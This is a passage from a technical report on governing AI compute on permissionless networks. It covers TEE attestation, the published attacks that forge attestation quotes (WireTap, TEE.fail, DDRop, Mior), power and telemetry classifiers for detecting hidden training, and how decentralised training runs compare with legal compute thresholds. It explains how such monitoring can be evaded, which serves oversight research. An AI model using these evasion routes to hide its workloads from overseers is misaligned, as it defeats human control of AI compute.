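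An overseer also needs someone to demand a proof from, and the holder of an unidentified key can ignore the demand. A market could refuse to pay providers until they supply a proof, which might work for jobs that don't take too much compute to prove. It would not work for jobs that owners run on their own hardware outside any market.

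## Trusted hardware and attestation

Proving a computation cryptographically can take thousands of times longer than running it. Trusted hardware is much faster, because the chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded and then runs that software at nearly full speed. But a customer or overseer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and, as attacks published in 2025 showed, whoever physically holds the machine.

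### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor designed to isolate code and data from the machine's operator. Intel's older version, SGX, protects a section of a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so ordinary AI software can run inside it. Intel will eventually drop SGX in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

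A remote customer needs evidence that this isolation is real. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe how a TDX machine produces it:

1. When the operator starts the virtual machine, the processor hashes the software image. This hash is the measurement.
2. The customer sends a challenge, such as a random number, so that the operator can't reuse an old answer.
3. The virtual machine requests a report. The processor puts the measurement and the challenge into it and adds a code that only this processor can compute.
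4. A small Intel program on the same machine checks the code and signs the report. Intel has certified the signing key, so anyone can trace the signature back to Intel.
5. The customer checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with reference values, which are the hashes of software they are willing to accept.

The signed report is an attestation, which Intel calls a quote. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* explains that AMD's version works similarly, with a key that stays inside the chip.

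A matching hash is only useful if somebody knows what the software does. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a mid-2026 essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, points out that Google publishes the firmware for its TDX machines but not the source code. Customers can confirm that the firmware is Google's, but would have to reverse-engineer it to learn what it does. On Microsoft's cloud, the launch measurement covers a layer of Microsoft software, which then measures the customer's operating system separately.

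A valid quote also doesn't guarantee that the customer is connected to the machine that produced it. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues tested seven ways of tying a quote to an internet connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The weakness affected products including Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

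### Confidential GPUs

GPUs are outside the processor's protected area. Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, in which they encrypt the data they exchange with the processor and with each other. Each GPU also signs a report on its firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks this report before it uses the GPU, and a remote customer checks it together with the processor's quote.

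Only the processor's quote, not the GPU's report, covers the program that sends work to the GPU, so an Nvidia GPU's guarantees depend on an Intel or AMD chip.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost by running the same jobs on the same server with the protection on and off:

| Job | B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
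| Inference with adapted software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Inference with unadapted software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| Inference, model with 229 billion weights | 4 | About 1.5% |
| Inference, same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Inference, same model, short answers | 8 | About 14% |
| Training | 8 | 10% to 13% |

The GPU's arithmetic is about as fast as usual. The delays come from communication, since each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer and the GPUs have to encrypt what they send one another. Software that bundles many commands avoids most of the command delay. Training slows down more because it involves a lot of traffic between GPUs.

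Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low losses, but academic measurements are close to theirs. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4% to 8% on the older H100. Neither set of figures is of much use for estimating losses when training across strangers' machines. Asad and Grunseid used a single server, so they did not measure traffic between servers.

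### Networks that use trusted hardware

Phala rents out confidential virtual machines, some with GPUs. It counted 2,529 at the end of 2025, of which 813 were running. Secret Network runs blockchain programs on private data, and all its validating machines share one master key, which each keeps inside a TEE. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum. Chutes, the inference network that tests its providers' GPUs, has also moved to trusted hardware.

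Many other projects rely on Automata, whose software checks Intel quotes directly on a blockchain. These projects can admit a machine automatically, without anyone checking who owns it. *Physical integrity* reports that Automata operates on 11 blockchains.

Requiring trusted hardware excludes most home computers, because Intel has withdrawn SGX from its consumer processors and offers TDX only on server chips. Darkbloom, a project from Eigen Labs, tries to include them by running inference on ordinary Macs. It relies on Apple's operating system to keep a Mac's owner out of the inference process, without the hardware memory encryption that TDX provides. The essay compares this to trusting that nobody can break into a well-secured container from the machine hosting it.

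### What a valid quote covers

Suppose a provider starts a virtual machine containing a standard inference program, which then downloads a model. The measurement is the same whether the model is permitted or restricted, because the model arrived after launch. An overseer could require a program that refuses any model not on an approved list. The measurement would then cover that rule too, provided someone the overseer trusts had examined the program.

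A customer who rents a whole machine normally supplies the software. If nobody else knows what that software does, the attestation quote shows only that an unknown program started unmodified. This supports the correctness claim, that the provider ran what the customer sent, but gives an overseer no evidence about whether the workload is permitted.

Completeness is even harder to establish, because an attestation quote describes only one virtual machine. It doesn't cover the other virtual machines on the server, what the GPU did before and after the job, or what the owner's other computers are doing.

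Attestation helps a little more with identity. Every TDX quote can be traced to an identifier for the physical machine, so a network could detect one server operating under two names. This should be more reliable than recognising a chip from its memory timings. But Intel doesn't attach an owner or an address to the identifier.

### Attesting to a model

PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, extends attestation from the program to the model and data it uses. In property attestation, a verifier checks whether a system has a certain property, such as using an approved model, and gets the acceptable reference values from a trusted authority. For AI rules, that authority could be a regulator.

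When someone requests a fine-tuning job, for example, PAL\*M hashes the starting model, the training data, the settings and the finished model inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor includes these hashes in its quote along with the GPU's report. A verifier can check that the finished model came from the starting model and data without seeing any of them. Similar quotes can link a model to its score on a set of test questions, or an answer to the model that produced it. Verifiers can also chain these quotes to trace an answer back to the fine-tuning job.

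Large datasets are hard to verify because they don't fit in protected memory, and training programs read them from disk in random order. An operator could alter the data between reads. PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the hashes together, which gives the same result in any order. It includes each record's position number in the hash, so an operator can't swap records unnoticed.

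Chantasantitam and colleagues report that PAL\*M adds less than 11% overhead to common operations. With the data kept on disk, training GPT-2 took 425 minutes instead of 401. The slowdown is much larger for a single answer because PAL\*M has to hash the whole model. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B took 43 seconds instead of 15. Over a session of 50 questions, hashing the model once added about 13% to the total time.

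For an overseer with a list of approved models, a quote that covers the model's weights is much closer to a permission check than a plain quote is. Covering the weights also avoids a weakness of text-based audits of paid services. But the quote identifies the weights by their hash, so a lightly fine-tuned copy of a banned model would look like an unknown model unless the operator also supplied the quote for the fine-tuning.

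The training test used one GPU, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. PAL\*M produces a quote only when somebody asks for one. Unless the network required a quote for every job, a customer could train a restricted model with ordinary software and an overseer would have no quote to examine. The design also assumes that nobody physically tampers with the hardware.

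### WireTap and TEE.fail

Two attacks in autumn 2025 showed how weak that last assumption is when the provider owns the machine. On 30 September, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX on servers with an older type of memory. With physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment, they obtained a key that let them forge SGX quotes that passed Intel's own checks. They used a forged quote to join Secret Network's test network and obtain its master secret.

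*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, followed four weeks later and covered current servers, including those with TDX. The attack again required physical access and under $1,000 of equipment, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at around $170,000. The machines tested were fully up to date and had Intel's highest trust rating, so an overseer could not have avoided the problem by rejecting outdated machines. One of the forged quotes contained nonsense in place of real measurements and still passed verification.

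In the most important result for AI workloads, Chuang and colleagues passed Nvidia's check by presenting a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, while running a language-model application with no protection. A customer would have seen valid evidence from both the processor and the GPU. The newest AMD processors were also vulnerable to key theft from inside a confidential virtual machine.

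Intel responded in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research "does not change Intel's previous out of scope statement" about physical attacks. AMD took the same position, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. Chuang and colleagues add that, according to Intel, no update can fix the memory encryption in current processors.

*DDRop*, by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), disclosed another cheap physical attack in September. It breaks the assumption that data in protected memory are up to date, affects both Intel and AMD machines, and can be used to forge TDX quotes. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, disclosed the same month, that lets a malicious host read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation without physical tampering. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue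 Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a second attack, Skyfall, that also exposes protected data. Manufacturers can often fix software flaws with an update, but they can't fix the physical attacks on current chips that way.

### Why anonymous possession matters

The chip makers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company. An outsider would have to get past armed guards, biometric locks and cameras to reach a server in one of Google's data centres. Customers also have a contract with Google and can sue.

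Manufacturers' threat models exclude attackers with physical access to the hardware, but on a permissionless network the provider has that access, and the provider is the party the customer wants protection from. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that in an ordinary cloud, the companies that own the hardware, manage the host and run the workload are usually the same or have contracts with one another. In a permissionless system, they may be strangers using pseudonyms. An attestation quote looks the same whether the server is in a guarded building or, in the paper's example, a garage.

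An overseer is in a worse position than a customer, who may notice if a cheating provider's results look wrong. If the customer and provider both want to hide a restricted workload, they could produce attestation quotes for a permitted job while the machine trains something else, and neither would complain. The attack costs less than many of the graphics cards on these networks.

Running the same job on several providers makes false results easier to detect, because one honest provider is enough to reveal them, as in refereed delegation. But if the providers all hold the same secret, adding more of them increases the risk of a leak, since any dishonest one can reveal it. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this risk on Secret Network, where they obtained the master key for the whole network by breaking into a single machine's TEE.

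### Vouching for the building

The WireTap researchers recommended that networks stop letting arbitrary machines join as trusted members. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could operate a machine or began to do so, and none promised to stay open to anyone with a valid quote. Phala, for example, now advertises that workloads run only on listed processors in verified data centres.

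An allowlist requires someone to approve each machine. A signature from a company that can confirm the machine's location would be preferable, and some clouds already provide one. Microsoft's attestation shows that a virtual machine is running in Azure. Secret Network accepts this in place of manual approval, while machines elsewhere must be on a list or approved by a network vote. Amazon's Nitro system also produces signed attestations, but it doesn't encrypt memory and relies entirely on Amazon.

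Google was the main exception until recently. Anyone could download its published firmware, run it on a TDX server at home and get a quote that looked as if it came from Google. Google now offers a public registry for checking whether the machine identifier in a quote belongs to one of its hosts. Flashbots, which builds software for Ethereum, has added this check to its verification tool. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how customers can use the registry.

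#### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel is developing a version that any hosting company could use. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard from July, defines an endorsement as a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The hosting company, or a service acting for it, signs the endorsement. A verifier then checks that the machine identifier in the endorsement matches the one in the quote. Someone with a server at home can still produce a quote, but not an endorsement signed by a recognised company.

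The scheme depends on the signer being trustworthy, and under the draft, each verifier decides which signers to trust. The scheme also has no built-in way to cancel a single endorsement. An owner who sells a machine is supposed to reset it, which gives it a new identifier and makes old endorsements useless. But the owner might not reset it, and endorsements made with Intel's tool are valid for five years by default. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data centre could move an endorsed machine elsewhere and keep using its endorsement.

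Adoption is at an early stage. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced a first version of the tool that extracts machines' identifiers, the step before signing. As of mid-2026, no hosting company outside the big clouds offered its own endorsement.

An endorsement also doesn't cover the software that controls the server. A pseudonymous customer might rent an entire machine in a respectable data centre and run the host software themselves, which may allow software attacks like Mior even if nobody can touch the hardware. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Mahhouk and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by combining the processor's quote with evidence from a separate security chip that the data centre vouches for. The method can also check the host software, but only if the data centre gives customers access to the security chip, and not all do.

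#### Human witnesses

Networks including Secret Network, Phala and Oasis belong to the Proof of Cloud alliance (iExec, *Proof of Cloud*), which has started sending people to confirm, without the hosting companies' help, that a given machine is under a given data centre's control. At its first ceremony in late 2025, witnesses attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025).

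This approach doesn't depend on a signature from one company, but someone has to verify every processor. *Physical integrity* reports that by mid-2026 the alliance was not yet using its planned stages with cryptographic checks and continuous monitoring, and outsiders could not search its register of machines. Until monitoring starts, a visit shows only where a machine was on that day.

### Whether endorsed entry is still permissionless

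According to one essay, a network that requires hosting companies to endorse machines can still be permissionless. If any hosting company can sign endorsements and the network accepts every properly endorsed machine, nobody at the network decides who gets in. The essay concedes that this depends on how strictly "permissionless" is defined, and that full openness would need chips that resist physical attack without anyone vouching for them. Such chips are still being researched and are years away from production.

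A reader replied that this seemed to mean giving up on TEEs and trusting Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author answered that guarded data centres close the gap that TEE.fail exposed, and that broader endorsements are meant to reduce dependence on a few companies. Another reader argued that every open network needs some filter against Sybil attacks, so requiring existing members to endorse new ones could make a network less concentrated if the process were sound.

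The argument that a network can require recognised companies to take charge of its machines and still be permissionless is strongest for people who rent servers. They can join under a pseudonym if the hosting company lets them, and with enough hosting companies, no single one could keep them out. The argument is weak for people who own hardware. Someone with a suitable server at home can't join unless a recognised company takes charge of the machine, which makes that company a gatekeeper and undercuts the original idea of pooling strangers' machines.

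The same change also helps an overseer. An endorsement names a company that knows where the machine is and probably has records of who pays for it. The essay treats government demands for such records as a threat to customers, but an overseer could also use them to connect a pseudonym to a person. However, the endorsement itself names only the machine's owner, and machines that never join such a network don't need one.

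### What the isolation hides

Endorsed machines can also run restricted workloads, and a TEE makes those workloads harder to notice. In confidential mode, the provider can't read the prompts, weights or output, so it has little to report to an overseer.

Confidential mode also restricts the tools an overseer might use to observe the GPU. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia disables detailed profiling, which records the operations a GPU performs, and limits precise timing to prevent both from leaking protected data. An overseer inside the data centre would therefore depend on the customer's software to report what the job is doing, and on the attestation quote for evidence of what that software is.

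A provider or data centre that can't read a job can still measure the electricity it uses. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, confidential mode reduced the GPUs' power use only slightly when they ran at nearly their usual speed, and by about a fifth in a test where they repeatedly had to wait for data.

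## Recognising training from power use and machine telemetry

Workload classification uses outside signals, such as electricity use, to infer whether a machine is training a model, running one or doing something unrelated. It doesn't require reading the code or data. Training logs, proofs and attestation quotes describe particular jobs, but a sensor records whatever the machine does, declared or not, so classification bears more directly on the completeness claim. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asks whether cloud companies could use the general data they already collect to recognise workloads such as a training run above a compute threshold, while preserving customers' privacy. Several teams tested parts of this idea in 2026.

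### What training looks like from outside

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) lists signals an overseer might use, including power draw, traffic between chips, and counters inside the chip that record how many operations it performs and how heavily it uses its memory. Baker and colleagues consider it very difficult to tap the links between individual chips. Taps on the cables between servers are more practical but capture less traffic.

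Each training step consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that calculates how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimiser update that adjusts the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as running only the forward pass on it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the optimiser update was the easiest phase to recognise. Memory speed limits this phase more than arithmetic speed does, so the chip's power draw drops briefly.

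Large training runs also have a slower rhythm, because all the GPUs compute at the same time and then wait while they exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) puts this rhythm at about one cycle a second, with computing taking up 55% to 80% of each cycle. Estimates of how far the power falls during the wait vary widely. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) assumes a drop of about 30%, while *EasyRider* (2026) reports that the power use of large clusters may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second. A service that answers customers' questions usually has no such rhythm, because requests join and leave the queue at every step.

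### A clamp on one GPU

In a study published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU, and measured the current about ten million times a second. The readings don't pass through any software that the GPU's operator controls. They tested 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. Each model ran inference and three kinds of training, ten times each, producing 680 five-second traces. Another 250 traces came from 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or leaving the GPU idle, for a total of 930.

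Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees. It first detects whether a trace shows AI work, and then whether that work is training. To test it on unfamiliar models, they repeatedly fitted it to traces from some of the language models and ran it on traces from the others. It classified 97% of the traces correctly.

Accuracy can be misleading when one class is more common than the others. Of the 930 traces, 510 showed training, so a program that always answered "training" would be right 55% of the time. The F1 score corrects for this by combining two measures for each class. Precision is the share of the program's "training" verdicts, for example, that are right, and recall is the share of actual training that it finds:

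F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. A classifier that always output "training" would score 0.71 on that class and 0 on the other two, for a macro F1 of 0.24. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier scored 0.955. It still scored 0.928 with 256 times fewer samples, so an overseer could use a much slower probe.

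Real monitoring would be harder in some respects. Each trace contained a single job running without a break, and every training trace included at least one complete optimiser update. The inference traces covered processing prompts but not generating answers. The experiment also used one GPU, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would work on another type of GPU.

### Counters inside the GPU

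Rahman and Tajdari's June 2026 study covered much more hardware and needed no probe. The team took readings every second from nine counters built into Nvidia's GPUs. The counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the rest of the computer. The team collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including a laptop chip and two desktop gaming cards. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as cryptocurrency mining and video processing.

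Their classifier, also a random forest, classifies 30 seconds of readings at a time and was 98.2% accurate. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. It also worked on a GPU model it had no examples from, provided it had learned from the other eight. A classifier that had learned from a single consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre cards. An overseer of a permissionless network would therefore need examples from many kinds of hardware.

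### Timing a GPU's replies

Monfared and colleagues assumed in February 2026 that the party under inspection might control both the computer and its GPU, so their method doesn't rely on the counters. A checker sends the GPU a calculation and times the reply, which takes longer if the GPU is busy with something else. On Nvidia T4 and H100 GPUs, they tried hash puzzles, matrix multiplications, chains of calculations that a GPU must do in order, and their memory test.

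The memory test stored 60 gigabytes of random data on an H100. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the GPU's own. A language model with 72 billion weights pushed some of the data out of GPU memory, and the delay was easy to see.

These tests can show that a GPU is busy or its memory is full, but not why. The competing jobs in the experiments were language models running inference, and a permitted job of the same size would presumably cause the same delay. Monfared and colleagues have not set formal thresholds or measured error rates.

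### Comparing the signal with a declaration

An overseer who knows what a machine is supposed to be doing may not need to recognise training. The overseer can record what permitted work looks like and then flag anything different. Scher and Thiergart described this approach, and Kimpson (2026) tests it in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The permitted work in the test was reading prompts, generating text and idling, all on one H200 with a small language model.

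The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even though it had no examples of training to learn from. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but less than half an hour of that time was text generation and the rest was idling. The false-alarm rate during text generation could therefore be as high as six an hour.

The recordings of permitted work have to be complete and fairly varied. When Kimpson left idling out of the recordings, the detector raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. When the recordings came from a single session, it flagged 29% of the same text generation on other days. A data centre that runs a few known programs can manage these requirements. On a whole-machine rental market, every customer may bring a new program, and somebody trustworthy would have to record it first.

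Kimpson also ran two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on the new recordings. One labelled 2.4% of the prompt reading as training, and the other labelled all of it as training. Differences in equipment and model size may explain some of this, but an overseer would not have known beforehand which version to use.

Some of these studies also tested the detectors against operators who disguised their training. The detectors still caught most of it, but less than half in the hardest cases.

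### A meter for a whole building

A meter on a data centre's power supply would be easier to install than a clamp on every GPU. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter being used to detect the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. With at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. They had no measurements from a real facility, so these figures depend on how realistic their model is. Other work, such as inference on large batches of stored documents, can also have a regular rhythm.

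This kind of meter would be of little use for scattered machines, because the rhythm's strength comes from many GPUs pausing together. Kimpson and colleagues found that on a single A100 at full capacity, the rhythm changed the power draw by only a few watts out of about 370, which would be hard to pick out on a household's electricity meter. Covenant-72B's participants trained separately for 30 steps between exchanges and had no common power supply to meter.

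### How many alarms would be false

As with audits of paid services, most alarms from even an accurate classifier would be false if training were rare. Suppose an overseer checks 10,000 machines once, with the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured:

| Machines that are training | Training machines flagged | Other machines flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 305 | 94% |
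| 200 | 198 | 300 | 60% |
| 2,000 | 1,978 | 245 | 11% |

With 20 machines training, the overseer gets 325 alarms, which include practically all of the 20 but are otherwise false. The false-alarm rate would need to fall from 3.06% to about 0.2% for half the alarms to be right. In Rahman and Tajdari's data, 97% of the alarms were right, largely because 62% of the runs were training. F1 scores also depend on the mix of jobs, because they are calculated partly from precision, the share of alarms that are right.

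Continuous monitoring adds to the problem because a day contains 2,880 periods of 30 seconds. At the same error rate, a machine that never trains would set off about 88 false alarms daily. An overseer could wait for several alarms close together, as Kimpson's monitor does. This removes isolated errors, but a permitted job that resembles training for hours would still trigger the monitor. The overseer could also require stronger evidence for each alarm, but would then miss more training.

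Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't by itself establish a violation. If the 325 alarms came from known data centres, inspectors could ask for explanations and visit, but they wouldn't know where to go if each machine were identified only by a public key.

### Who holds the sensor

A cloud company knows where its machines are and controls the system underneath the customer's software, so it can read the counters itself. An inspector with access to the building can attach a probe, though Gargiulo and Kulp expect this would probably require continuous on-site monitoring.

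On anonymous hardware, only the provider can reach the machine, so the readings come from the party the overseer wants to check. Without another safeguard, they are no more reliable than the provider's word. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results apply to an uncooperative hardware owner only if the chip protects its counters from tampering and signs the readings. Trusted hardware could sign the readings, but its guarantees are weakest when the provider keeps the machine at home.

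Monfared and colleagues' tests partly avoid this problem because the checker measures the delay directly. But the tests reveal much less about the job, and the provider has to agree to take part.

Classification is more promising when the provider is honest and only the customer is hiding something. Rahman and Tajdari consider a similar case, in which a cloud company monitors a tenant who rents its GPUs. A provider on a permissionless network could read the same counters on its own card and check the power reading with a smart plug, as Rahman and Tajdari did with a desktop computer. The provider might then notice that a customer was training a model, even if it couldn't read the customer's code or data. It would still need a reason to look and a reason to report a paying customer. If the provider and the customer are the same person, no honest party takes the readings.

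### Training that is allowed

Even if the readings are genuine and the classifier is right that a GPU is training, the job could still be legal. Rahman and Tajdari's training runs include training a small image classifier on standard test pictures, as well as fine-tuning language models. Kimpson's detector responded to a run that calculated weight changes and then discarded them all in the same way as it did to ordinary training, so an alarm doesn't establish that a new model exists.

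O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest that chips could report how much compute a training run used, what data went into it and which techniques the developer applied. An overseer would need this kind of information to judge whether a run was allowed, and classifying a workload as training doesn't provide it. Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their counters reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. This protects customers' privacy but also prevents the overseer from telling a restricted model from a permitted one.

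Power readings alone are also a weak check on whether a workload stays under a compute threshold. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), by the same team, found that they put only a loose upper bound on total computation, because the energy needed for one operation varies so much. In the worst case on an A100, the readings couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the most the GPU could have done in that period at its declared number format.

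Serving a restricted model is even harder to detect, because the classifier would correctly label it as inference and raise no alarm. Classification is most useful where a rule forbids all training on certain machines, for example at a site licensed only to serve approved models. Permissionless networks offer fine-tuning and joint training as ordinary uses of their machines, so detecting training there would not by itself show a violation.

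## How much restricted work the networks can carry, and where oversight can attach

The larger the jobs that permissionless networks can run on strangers' machines, the more an overseer needs to worry about them. Covenant-72B, the largest permissionless training run with a known amount of training text, used about a twentieth of the compute at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Serving a finished model takes far fewer machines than training one, and the networks already do it.

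### How distant machines train one model

Training a model with 671 billion weights over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second would take about 5,000 years if machines exchanged full results after every step, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Low-communication training lets participants work separately for many steps before sharing an update, as Covenant-72B's peers did. DiLoCo, an early version, allows up to 500 steps between exchanges with little loss of quality. Participants can also shrink each update by rounding its numbers and sending only the largest, then adding what they left out to a later update. Covenant-72B's peers computed for 20 minutes at a time and spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so communication took up about 5.5% of the run.

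Splitting a model into stages, as Agora did, suits cards with little memory. The communication burden also shrinks relative to computing as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data passing between machines but quadruples the computing. Avraham and colleagues report that the Agora run was 63% as efficient as centralised training on H100s.

### Covenant-72B and the legal thresholds

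Training a language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token: two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which gives:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

The fine-tuning that turned it into a chatbot added only about 1%.

The table applies the same formula to other runs. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience accepted only approved participants. Marin, an open research project, doesn't use a permissionless network but is included for scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes Marin's current run as the largest "open and live" one in history. The model uses only 23 billion of its weights for each token, so the estimate counts only those.

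| Run | Who could contribute | Weights | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agora | Anyone | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.3% |
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved participants | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6% |
| Consilience | Approved participants | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3% |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 5% |
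| Marin | Not a permissionless network | 23 billion in use | 18 trillion (planned) | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 25% |

Covenant-72B reached about 0.5% of California's threshold.

Lidin and colleagues report that an average of 16.9 peers, or at least 135 B200s, contributed to each round. Their settings imply that the run needed just over 80 days of uninterrupted work. At that rate, the same machines would take more than four and a half years to reach the EU threshold.

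The resulting model is well behind the current frontier. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. More compute also didn't reliably produce a better model in these runs. Consilience used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but the checkpoint that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would score on four-option questions.

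Later projects have announced larger models, though a model's size alone doesn't determine its training compute. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports on a model with 100 billion weights from another team on Bittensor. The model would have to train on about 17 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a much bigger run on Subnet 3, the part of Bittensor where Covenant-72B trained. The subnet's releases since then have been smaller than planned, including dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, with 10 billion weights. greyAll's model card *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a successor with 110 billion weights, all still random because pre-training had not begun.

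### How fast the networks are growing

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in December 2025 that the compute used in the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while compute for frontier training had recently grown fivefold a year. Decentralised runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the training of models such as xAI's Grok 4. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, so Epoch AI considers it unlikely that they will reach frontier scale this decade.

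Decentralised training runs are much closer to the legal thresholds than to the frontier. If their compute grows 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B's level, a run would pass the EU threshold in spring 2027 and California's around the end of that year.

Growth in 2026 seems to have been slower than this. Epoch AI put the largest runs of 2025 at up to 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for Covenant-72B. Twenty-fold growth from there would have taken the networks past the EU threshold by December 2026, but none of the decentralised runs in the table comes close to that threshold. Epoch AI may also have overestimated the starting point. It estimated that the network behind Covenant-72B ran at 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, about 13 times more than Lidin and colleagues' settings imply.

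How far the networks could grow depends on how many owners would join. Epoch AI calculates that Folding@home's volunteers, at their peak, could have supplied 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU threshold. Kryś and colleagues caution against converting Folding@home's figure directly into training compute, because training a model is very different from simulating proteins. Bitcoin's mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a data centre that could train at 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. People spent that much on mining because the returns were good, and no training network has yet offered owners similar returns.

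Adding machines also makes low-communication training less effective. In published experiments with DiLoCo, going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI estimates, by rough extrapolation, that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a centralised run to reach the same performance. A network could therefore cross a legal compute threshold with a model considerably weaker than those the threshold was meant to cover.

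### Serving and post-training

At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Covenant-72B takes up 144 gigabytes, so five graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each could hold it. Volunteers can also use BigScience's *Petals* software to run a model together over the internet, with each person hosting part of it. Petals generates up to six tokens a second with Llama 2 70B, which is fast enough for a chatbot, and supports models with up to 405 billion weights.

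Generating a token takes only about two operations per weight. Covenant-72B would have to generate 3.3 trillion tokens before serving it used as much compute as training it did. A small group could therefore use a restricted model for years without its compute use looking large. Offering the model to millions of people would take far more compute, and Kryś and colleagues note that serving a model at scale still requires specialised hardware that usually sits in large clusters and costs more than most people can afford.

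Training thresholds don't address any of this. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compares the EU AI Act, a revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging approach, and finds that none of them attaches duties to inference. Ansari also notes that developers can get more out of a model without additional training compute by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts.

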